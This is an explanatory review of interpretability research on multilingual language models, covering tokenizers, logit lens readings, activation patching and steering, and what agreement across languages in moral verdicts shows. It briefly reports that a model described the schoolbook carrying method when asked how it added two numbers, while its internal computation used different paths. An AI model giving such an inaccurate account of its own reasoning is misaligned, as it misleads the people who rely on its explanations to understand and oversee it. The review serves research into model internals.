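# Latent English, shared representations and agreement across languages in the moral judgments of language models

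## How a language model answers one question in several languages

A multilingual language model reads and writes many languages using one set of numerical weights, which its developers train on text in all of those languages together. People ask such models moral, legal and political questions in their own languages, and researchers often ask one model the same question in several languages to see whether the answers match. The meaning of a match depends on how the model produces its answers. Studies suggest that many models process other languages through middle stages that look close to English, or that are much the same for every language. If the model forms its answer in those stages, matching replies in English, Hindi and Chinese may all come from the same internal processing.

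A normative question asks what someone ought to do, or what ought to be allowed, rather than what is the case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) rely on the same everyday idea in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of tests of moral competence in language models. They take ethics to concern what one ought to do, where failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. A model's verdict is its final answer to a normative question, for example "wrong" or "permissible". Cross-lingual agreement means that a model gives the same verdict on the same question in different languages. It does not include agreement between different models, or between a model and the people who speak the language.

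Suppose someone asks a model "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary without permission?" and wants a one-word answer, "wrong" or "permissible". In two separate conversations, the same model gets the question in Hindi (क्या दोस्त की डायरी बिना इजाज़त पढ़ना ग़लत है?) and in Chinese (未经允许看朋友的日记是错的吗？). It answers "wrong" in all three languages (ग़लत in Hindi and 错 in Chinese).

### From words to tokens

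Before a language model processes text, a component called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers usually build tokenizers from text in which English dominates, so other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran 2,009 professionally translated sentences through nine tokenizers. The tokenizer that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o split English sentences into about 26 tokens on average and their Hindi translations into about 41, or 1.57 times as many. GPT-4's older tokenizer produced 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, because it mostly split Hindi into single characters or bytes.

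The diary question therefore enters the model as three sequences of different lengths with almost no tokens in common. The model has to build whatever the three runs later share.

### Layers and hidden states

The model next replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each vector draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each vector separately. The layer adds its results to each vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the running sum of these updates is called the residual stream.

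Word order affects what the hidden state at a given word can reflect. In the English question, "without permission" comes after "diary", so the state at "diary" can reflect that the diary belongs to a friend but not that permission is missing. The Chinese question opens with "without permission", so the state at 日记 ("diary") can reflect the missing permission. The last position, where the model begins its answer, is the only one from which attention can reach the whole question in all three languages, so it is a natural place to compare them.

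### The final output step

After the last layer, an output step turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs again, so a word that the tokenizer splits into three pieces takes three runs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for non-specialists, explains that each run yields one token and that the model uses only its weights and the text of the prompt. The model therefore carries nothing over from the English conversation to the Hindi one.

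A model therefore assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it prints one. Suppose it gives "wrong" a probability of 95 per cent in English and the Hindi equivalent 55 per cent. It will most likely print the same verdict in both languages, and a count of matching answers will miss the difference. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared the probabilities of the answer options for questions on topics such as euthanasia, asked in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The larger models of that time were reasonably consistent across translations, and more so on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones.

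### Chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates this text token by token, like any other output, and uses what it has already written as input for each new token. Its verdict on the diary therefore draws on this reasoning as well as on the question.

The input language is the language of the question, and the reasoning language is the language of the chain of thought. The two can differ, as when a model receives a question in Hindi and reasons in English. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) vary them separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, and note that they control only the text that the model writes, not its internal computation.

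A language model's explanation of its answer may not match how it computed that answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel internal paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, its answer was the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Likewise, a paragraph of Hindi reasoning about friendship and privacy does not establish that the model reached its verdict in Hindi, or that the reasons in the paragraph produced the verdict.

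### Tools for looking inside

Researchers have several ways to examine hidden states. Some only read them, while others change them and watch what happens to the output.

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which words that state is closest to. With the Hindi version of the diary question, it might show the English word "wrong" some layers before ग़लत. The reading is approximate. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high early on, and that the model may use information that never appears among the top-ranked words.

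Researchers can also read hidden states with a linear probe. They collect states from many questions, label each question (for example, as describing something unfair or not) and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the state. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses logistic regression, which gives a likelihood that the information is present. If a probe works on new examples, that is good evidence that the state carries the information, though the model may not use it.

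Researchers can test what a model uses by activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completed a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". They then copied the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" from a run about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the model answered "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for that state, so its reading alone only loosely indicated what effect the state could have. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) likewise uses probes to test whether a model encodes something and patching to measure how much a component matters for a prediction. For the diary question, researchers could copy a state from the Hindi run into an English run about a harmless act and see whether the English verdict changes to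 "wrong".

A feature is a direction in a hidden state that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as rabbits or secrecy. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of such directions. Steering adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the hidden states to push the output toward some property. Anthropic reports a similar intervention on Claude as it wrote a rhyming couplet and was about to end a line with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the rabbit concept from its internal state, the line ended in "habit". When they injected the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. A similar experiment on moral judgment would add a direction for harm while the model processes the diary question, and check whether "wrong" becomes more likely in all three languages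 or only in one.

### Why people compare languages

Nobody can look up whether it is wrong to read the diary, as they could the capital of France. Snoswell and colleagues point out that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 52 nevertheless compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdsourced or expert judgments. The survey also found that 28 papers tested whether models were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated queries, which requires no such standard.

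Consistency checks can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests a chess program that plays better than any human, so no human can say whether its evaluation of a given position is correct. Rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling left doesn't change the game, so the evaluation should stay the same, but in rare cases it changed a great deal. The same method exposed inconsistencies in legal decisions, where GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant suspects bail if they had committed more crimes. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which one, and it can't detect an error when both answers are wrong in the same way.

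Translating a question, like rotating the board, should leave the question unchanged. Moore and colleagues expect a person fluent in several languages to answer translations of one question similarly, and they assume that this consistency is necessary for having a value at all. Models are not always consistent. In a case that Li and colleagues describe, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Researchers call the share of items whose verdict changes in this way the flip rate. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that verdicts often differed by language.

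The comparison with chess is limited because Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even if nobody knows it, and people dispute whether many moral questions have one. Translation can also alter the question. The words for "friend" and "permission" do not carry the same expectations everywhere, and a model might treat a question in Hindi as a hint that the person asking lives among Indian customs. A change in the answer between languages is therefore a warning sign, but it proves an error only if the question has one true answer and the translation has preserved its meaning.

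### Judged three times, or once?

In the diary case, the model answers "wrong" in all three languages. Among people, answers in different languages often come from different speakers with different upbringings, but here the same weights produced all three. The matching answers could therefore reflect three separate judgments or only one.

The model runs separately on each of the three versions, but the step that settles the verdict may be the same each time. The model may turn each version into a language-neutral representation, one that is the same for a given meaning in any language, and then apply the same evaluation to it. Hindi and Chinese would then affect only how the model reads the question and writes the answer. Alternatively, the Hindi and Chinese texts may each trigger associations that the model learned from writing in that language, and these separate processes may produce equivalent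 answers. Anthropic asked whether its own model has a "French Claude" running alongside a "Chinese Claude" or a common core. Its evidence pointed to a shared conceptual space, but that evidence came from simple tasks such as naming the opposite of "small", and a model may reach moral verdicts differently.

Another possibility is that the model tends to answer "wrong" whenever someone asks whether something is wrong. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates language models with the methods economists use to judge surveys about what people would pay, and it describes models that voted yes at nearly every price. Asking whether it is permissible to read the diary would help reveal such a tendency.

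Ludwig Wittgenstein compared checking a memory against that same memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* sets the remark in context. If one evaluation produced all three verdicts on the diary, their agreement is likewise no more evidence that they are right than a single verdict would be. Agreement is stronger evidence if the model reached the verdicts by separate routes, though they can still share a source, as different newspapers can print the same agency report.

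### A stable answer and a right answer

A model's verdict can be stable without being right. Psychologists and statisticians call stability reliability and correctness validity. Where an answer key exists, researchers can measure the gap between them. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts were pointing. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, was the least accurate entry in the study, with correct answers in 43% of trials. It was consistent with itself in 96%, so it would have passed a screen for consistency by someone who had no answer key.

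Agreement across languages is mainly evidence that a model's answer is stable. If the model still answers "wrong" when a question is translated into Hindi and Chinese, a user has some reason to expect the same answer in Spanish, however the model arrived at it. But translation is only one way to change a question. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others. They cite a case in which models gave substantially different and even opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for brief open-ended replies instead of multiple choice. A model's verdict on the diary might therefore be the same in every language but change when the prompt no longer offers the two options.

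Agreement across languages is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, and its strength depends on whether the model judged once. If a single evaluation lies behind all three answers, the Hindi and Chinese ones add next to no evidence about the diary beyond the English one. This need not be a fault. We would expect a trilingual person with a settled view of diaries to give the same opinion in each language, but we would not count her as three witnesses. If the model reached its answers by separate routes, their agreement can be some evidence that the verdict is right, provided the routes do not share their mistakes. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) raises this problem for a panel of language models that rated political positions. Most of the raters learned from overlapping data, so agreement among nine models amounts to nine correlated readings and cannot distinguish a correct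 rating from a systematic error. Answers from one model in three languages have even more in common, because they also come from the same weights.

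## Signs of English in the middle layers

A model may judge the diary question once or three times, depending partly on what its middle layers represent while it processes the Hindi and Chinese versions. Under the latent English pivot hypothesis, a model handles other languages through English-like representations in those layers. Most of the early evidence came from the logit lens. Researchers first used it to find English in the middle layers in 2024, in models trained mostly on English text. Later studies found less English in other models, and researchers still dispute what it means when the logit lens shows English.

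### From a hidden state to a word

As a formula, the logit lens turns a middle-layer hidden state *h* into a probability for every token:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here "norm" rescales the state, as the model does before its final step. *U* is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the state gives each token a score, which is higher the more closely the state points in the direction of that token's row. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add to 1. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 9 and 6, the lens would give them 95% and 5%.

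*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a short translation prompt. The prompt gives Meta's Llama-2-7B four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" and a blank for the Chinese. The final layer ranked the right answer, 花 ("flower"), first. In the middle layers, the lens decoded the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

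### An English phase in Llama-2

English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though still about 2.6 billion tokens. Wendler and colleagues tested versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the model's numerical weights). The models translated words, repeated words and filled gaps in definitions, such as "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". To make clear which language the lens was decoding, the team chose as answers 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, plus smaller sets of German, French and Russian words that did not begin like their English equivalents.

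When the answer was a Chinese translation or a missing Chinese word, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, the lens showed probability spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. The English word was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable from layer 71. This late change from a shared representation to words of the output language is called the language transition.

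"Do Llamas Work in English?" suggests that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts, rather than translating into English and back. On this interpretation, English words lie closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English in training. "Flower" would then be the nearest available label for a concept that is not itself an English word. The paper also measured how closely each hidden state lined up with the directions of the vocabulary tokens. Until about layer 70, the alignment was only around 20% of a typical token's, and it rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's output. Much of the state therefore lay in directions that the lens cannot detect, where the model can keep the context and the language it has to answer in.

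The repetition task suggests that the tokenizer matters too, and that English is less prominent when a language has more whole-word tokens. When the model only had to copy a word, the English version still usually rose in probability first, but the effect was weaker. It disappeared for Chinese, where the Chinese word rose as early as the English one. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

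### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English words lie closest because of the training text, training on a different mix of languages should change which words lie closest. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with 166 words and three models of 13 billion parameters. The models were Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese; and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the models worked in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English, Swallow's to a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's mainly to Japanese.

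When LLM-jp had to answer in Chinese, its middle layers leaned toward Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, but when it had to answer in French, they leaned toward English.

The pattern largely held in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that added models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. Models trained from scratch on a balanced mixture of languages decoded mostly to their own language, while most of those adapted from English-centred models still relied mainly on English. The exception among the models trained from scratch was the French model Lucie-7B, which sometimes favoured English words, probably because French and English share so many. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, a model family not centred on English.

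A model trained on many languages may show several of them at once. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) tested Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced mixture of 23 languages, on 54 translation tasks across 13 languages. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, layers 20 to 27 decoded to several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output. On the same task, Llama 3.1-8B decoded mostly to English until its final layers. English was still the strongest language in Aya's middle layers, although in this example some of it could have come from the English prompt.

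These differences can affect an answer's content as well as its wording. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the Japanese school year begins. The answer is April, the fourth month, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools usually start. The correct answer appeared only in the later layers. LLM-jp did not show this error. In the 2025 study, Zhong and colleagues describe a similar question about Japan's longest river. The English-centred model's middle layers leaned toward the Mississippi, and its final answer was still inappropriate for Japan.

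These cases are the closest that the lens studies come to a moral question. If a model forms its verdict on the diary in English-like layers, American assumptions could affect the verdict it gives in Hindi. In the school-year example, however, the late layers replaced one answer with another, which suggests that they do more than translate a finished answer. Both cases are illustrations from small sets of factual questions, so they do not show how often either effect occurs with moral verdicts.

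### Latin letters that are not English

A token in Latin letters can belong to a language other than English. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B translate the French word "porte" into Hindi. The answer is दरवाज़ा, or "darwaza" in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, the lens sometimes decoded fragments of this Latin spelling, such as "aza".

They then counted such fragments in the last ten layers of Google's Gemma-2 9B as it translated from English. Fragments appeared with a probability above 10% in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese, the seventh language tested. While the model was choosing the first piece of a word, they appeared in no more than about 1% of cases in most languages. For the last piece, the figure rose to as much as 20%. The fragments therefore seem to relate more to spelling out a word than to choosing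 it. For example, as a model finishes writing ग़लत ("galat", or "wrong"), the lens might show "lat", which a researcher who counted every Latin-script token as English would misclassify.

The script of the input made little difference to the concept the model encoded. Saji and colleagues copied hidden states from prompts in native script and from romanised versions of the same prompts into another translation task. The two sets of states had almost identical effects on the output. When the model had to answer in romanised form, the answer became readable one or two layers earlier than in native script.

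### Nouns, verbs and steering

In most of these experiments, the model must produce a single word with one right answer, whereas ordinary writing allows many continuations. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, 720 sentences per model. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the middle layers. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. Across the experiment, nouns and verbs often appeared first in English. Function words, such as prepositions and articles, rarely did in Llama and Aya.

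The share of Mandarin words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Training languages explain the gap between Gemma and Aya better than tokenisation does, since Aya's developers covered 23 languages and Gemma's concentrated on English. If tokenisation were the cause, Gemma should show slightly less English than Aya, because it splits the study's Mandarin test words into fewer tokens (1.41 on average, against 1.47). Training languages do not explain every difference, though, as Mixtral showed more English than Llama in French and German, which both models had seen in quantity.

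Schut and colleagues also built steering vectors for 72 words, such as "animal", from sentences in each language, and added them to the hidden states as the model generated text. A second vector pushed the model toward the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Vectors derived from English sentences generally worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language.

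The paper argues that vectors from every language should work equally well if the model's concepts were language-neutral. It therefore rejects the conclusion of Wendler and colleagues and describes the space as centred on English. This is stronger evidence than a lens reading because steering changes what the model writes, but there is another possible explanation. A model trained on far more English may represent English sentences more precisely, so that English gives the cleanest estimate of a concept that all the languages share. Vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, though part of each depended on the language it came from.

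An experiment with capital cities also points to shared content. When the researchers blended the hidden states for one fact in two languages, the model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in those languages, but the language of the answer changed, most often to English. Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since choosing one correct word differs from writing an open-ended sentence. A model may also encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes.

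### From "decodes to English" to "thinks in English"

The lens can only return items from the vocabulary. A language-neutral representation of a flower has no token, so the lens must show it as "flower", "fleur", 花 or something similar. In a model trained mostly on English, the English word is likely to score highest, especially if the other languages lack whole-word tokens. Softmax then magnifies the lead, as when scores of 9 and 6 became 95% and 5%. The lens would therefore show English both for a model that translated everything into English and for a model whose neutral concepts happen to lie near English words. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) still lists both explanations.

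Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, raise another objection to the lens. It applies the output step to earlier layers, but training fits that step only to the final layer, and earlier layers may encode information differently. They cite work by Belrose and colleagues, who found that the lens's top prediction for BLOOM, a multilingual model, was often just the input token.

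A tool called the tuned lens tries to correct for this. For each layer, researchers train an adjustment that makes the hidden state predict the model's final output as well as possible. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided it because, when the final output is Chinese, training the adjustment to predict that output could remove the English stage they were looking for. So although the ordinary lens may show too much English, the tuned lens may show too little.

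Shani and Basirat analysed hidden states directly, without using the output vocabulary. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages through BLOOM and another multilingual model, mGPT, and modelled the region that each language's hidden states occupied at each layer. They estimated how likely each word's state was to belong to another language's region. In the middle layers, a typical language's region accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the words from the other languages, and English's share was not unusual. Many of the words that most clearly fell in another language's region were names, punctuation or words with similar spellings.

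That result weakens the general claim that multilingual models pass everything through a dominant language, but it is little evidence about Llama-2. The two models had under 2 billion parameters each, and English made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text. A hidden state could also remain recognisably Hindi while the concept it represents is closest to an English word.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the methods on the same hidden states, in up to 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The methods consistently disagreed, with the ordinary lens giving English the most weight, while the tuned lens and a region-based method like that of Shani and Basirat pointed more to the languages of the task. In Llama-3.1, for instance, the ordinary lens still showed a strong English signal at depths where the region-based method already pointed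 more to the task's languages.

The results also depended on the model. When Bayazit and colleagues gave the models translation tasks that did not involve English, English words competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. So the English readings are not just an artefact of the lens, but how much English appears depends on the method. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot determine which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly to check the readings.

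Even when the lens correctly shows that a hidden state is close to the English word "flower", later layers may not depend on that resemblance. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) notes that the lens cannot show exactly where a model makes decisions about meaning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifted toward English earlier than two models adapted to Japanese, but it also treats evidence from the lens as suggestive rather than causal. It could report only "English" and "non-English" because it could not separate Japanese from Chinese, which share many characters.

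Other evidence makes it less likely that models generally work by literally translating text into English. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, models sometimes do better on a task in another language than in English, which would be surprising if they had to translate it into English first. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites research in which shared representations in the middle layers developed largely independently of the mix of training languages. English may still have a causal role. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) swapped hidden states in Gemma 3 and found a default English signal one layer before the content of the text took effect.

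## Separating content from language by swapping internal states

Activation patching can show whether later layers use what a hidden state contains, which the logit lens cannot. Researchers copy a state between two prompts that differ in both topic and language, then check the output to see whether the state carried the topic, the language or both. Almost all of this work concerns single words, translated sentences and factual questions rather than moral verdicts.

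### How a patch works

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the earlier example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the researchers save the model's states from the Eiffel Tower prompt, run the Colosseum prompt unaltered for comparison, and then run it again with one saved state replacing the corresponding Colosseum state. Any shift from "Rome" toward "Paris" is the effect of the saved state.

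For a whole hidden state, the substitution is

h(R, j, p) ← h(S, j, q)

where S is the source prompt, R is the receiving prompt, j is the layer, and p and q are token positions. The later layers then continue from the new state as if the model had computed it from R. Researchers usually repeat the patch at one layer after another and record where the output changes.

A patch can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying from an Italian version finds where the model stores the language, while copying from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. The second prompt also has to be natural. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark with an older method that adds random noise to it. In GPT-2 XL, the noise produced a peak two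 to five times as high at certain layers, which could lead a researcher to overstate how localised the process is.

### A book, a lemon and four languages

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Llama-2-7B, using pairs of translation prompts that shared only their format. In one pair, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the source prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the receiving prompt. Each prompt began with five worked examples and ended at the opening quotation mark of the answer. For 200 such pairs, the team copied the hidden state at that mark, one layer at a time.

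The result depended on the layer, which they numbered from 0 to 31:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | book | Italian |

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. When the model produces it, the copied state must have contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept "book". At this position, Llama-2 therefore determines the output language before the concept.

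The fourth combination, "book" in Chinese, did not appear because the last position already held the language by the time it held the concept. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues patched the word being translated instead, replacing the state at the end of that word in a chosen layer and every later layer. The model then answered 书 with high probability, provided the replacement began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the last position had already received the relevant information from the word.

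### Averaging a concept over languages

These swaps still allow two explanations. The model may represent a concept separately from its language, or it may hold a German "book" and a Spanish "book" and have a separate way of translating each into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues distinguished the two by averaging. If the parts are separate, a hidden state is roughly the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*, and the average over *k* languages is

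c + (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₖ) / k

The concept stays intact and only the language parts blend. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be too garbled for the model to translate.

When Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the probability of the correct Chinese answer rose. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different worked examples brought no such gain, so the benefit came from combining languages rather than from averaging alone. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the other languages can correct the result when the model processes a word poorly in one language. They found the same improvement in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23, which was designed to be multilingual. The models could also define a concept from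 its averaged states about as well as from the word itself.

This is firmer evidence for language-neutral representations than any lens reading, since the model has to use the averaged state to answer. But it comes from easy cases, because the words were taken from a list of picturable objects. The team did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Concepts like "permission" and "privacy" are harder to picture than the objects on the list, and their meanings vary more between languages.

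### When shared concepts arise in training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns each language's concepts separately and merges them later. They examined 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages, taken during its training, and used 256 pairs of nouns, including abstract ones. They made the averaging test stricter by leaving out English and both languages of the receiving prompt, and they counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right.

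From early in training, the patched model produced the injected concept at least as accurately as it normally translated the same word for most language pairs. This was easy to achieve in the earliest snapshots, because the model often copied words instead of translating them. But the team found no sign of a long earlier period in which the concepts were specific to each language.

Körner and colleagues also took states from prompts in which the model merely copied English words. If the latent English pivot meant that the shared space was simply English, these states should work best for answers in every language. They did at first for English answers, but for Chinese or Russian answers the average over other languages worked as well or better. The training data again made a difference. In OLMo-2, which was trained on an English corpus containing some stray text in other languages, the English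 states were generally stronger and the shared concepts improved more gradually.

Native speakers then checked what the patched model had written and found that some of the apparent gains were changes in behaviour, not necessarily improvements in its ability to translate. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model chose "avocado", while the patched model chose "attorney", which the answer key expected. For "tour", the unpatched model copied the French word, which is also an English word, while the patched model wrote "tower". Körner and colleagues explain that averaging removes an ambiguity peculiar to one language and leaves the sense that most languages share.

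Averaging the Hindi, Chinese and English states for a normative word such as "wrong" could remove any meaning that only the Hindi word conveys. The averaged state would then look more neutral between languages than the state the model uses when it answers in Hindi.

### Telling content from a general signal

Even without averaging, a successful patch can be misleading. A state from an English run might improve a Hindi run because it carries either the meaning of the text or a general signal, such as "answer in English", that any English run would supply. Qian and Scherrer designed controls to distinguish these two explanations.

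They started from texts that a model handles well in one language condition and badly in another. For instance, it might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but poorly from Kashmiri. Call these the strong run and the weak run. The researchers patched only the last token of the prompt, which is the same in both (the colon after "English" or "Answer"), and they changed one layer at a time. They compared four donors, meaning four sources for what goes into the weak run:

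- **Matched:** the state from the strong run on the same text.
- **Shuffled:** the state from a strong run on a different text.
- **Mean:** the average state over all the strong runs, rescaled to the length of a typical state.
- **Mean difference:** the weak run's own state, plus the average strong state minus the average weak state.

Only the matched donor contains the content of the text in question, so the patch is supplying content if that donor alone works, and a general signal if all four donors work equally well.

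In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the first change was a switch to English. It appeared in six comparisons where the strong run translated into English and the weak run into another language. The researchers scored outputs from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. Between layers 15 and 16, the improvement over the unpatched output, measured against the English reference, jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. The other two donors did slightly better. Since a donor with the right text gave no advantage, the state at this point carries a default toward English but no measurable information about the sentence.

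Content followed one layer later. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer compared runs that translated into the same language, so switching languages could not improve the score. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the translation score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor, a state from the wrong text, lowered it by 2.35. These effects are small because the weak run was already writing in the right language, but the wrong text's state would lower the score only if it carried that text's content.

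Reading comprehension gave a much sharper result. The researchers took 943 multiple-choice items that the model had answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy in the weaker language rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. The shuffled donor levelled off at 0.26 and the mean donor at 0.24, about the same as guessing among four options. Between the same two layers, the share of items on which the patched run gave the same answer as the run in the stronger language rose from 30% to 80%.

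The model selected a particular language other than English later still, mostly at layers 22 to 24, and patching controlled this selection less well. Copying a state from a run that translated into Chinese switched 44% of Khmer outputs to Chinese. Patching rarely worked between closely related languages, switching 12% of outputs from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. A check with the logit lens placed these steps at similar layers.

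The same order appeared in two other models, though at different depths:

| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the English default built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already had a slight advantage in those layers, so the first two stages are less distinct. The reading-comprehension result held in all three models. By the last layer in Qwen and Llama, accuracy reached 0.98 or more with the matched donor but stayed near 0.25 with the shuffled donor.

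Qian and Scherrer also tried to switch Gemma's output to English using a handful of features that a sparse autoencoder had linked to particular languages. The output did not switch to English in at least 95% of cases, whereas copying or adding whole states had switched most outputs. A search for an "English feature" could therefore miss a signal that the model uses.

An experiment on attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer of a model, supports the idea of an English default. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) found that the heads that handle the target language are mostly different from those that handle the sentence's meaning. Disabling the 1% of heads most important for the target language left Gemma-3-12B unable to keep to that language when translating out of English, but it still wrote English when translating into English.

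### Where an answer is available and where the model computes it

Qian and Scherrer claim only that the answer to a reading question is available at the last position at layer 17 of Gemma. The experiment does not establish that Gemma computes the answer at that layer because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a state copied from a given layer already contains the results of all the layers before it. The patch would also succeed if the model had computed the answer earlier, at the tokens of the passage, and attention had then carried it to the last position.

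It is also unclear what the copied state contains. It might hold an understanding of the passage, the content of the correct option, or just the correct letter, such as "B", which is the same in both languages. Any of these would raise accuracy, and the shuffled donor would fail in all three cases because its letter would be right only about a quarter of the time. The ambiguity is worse with a two-option moral question, because a state that carries only "the second option" would look like a transferred judgment. Using the same donors to test moral verdicts would therefore require further controls.

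Failed patches are hard to interpret too. If a patch at the last token has no effect, the information may be at other tokens or spread over several layers. The model may also have backup heads, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as taking over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

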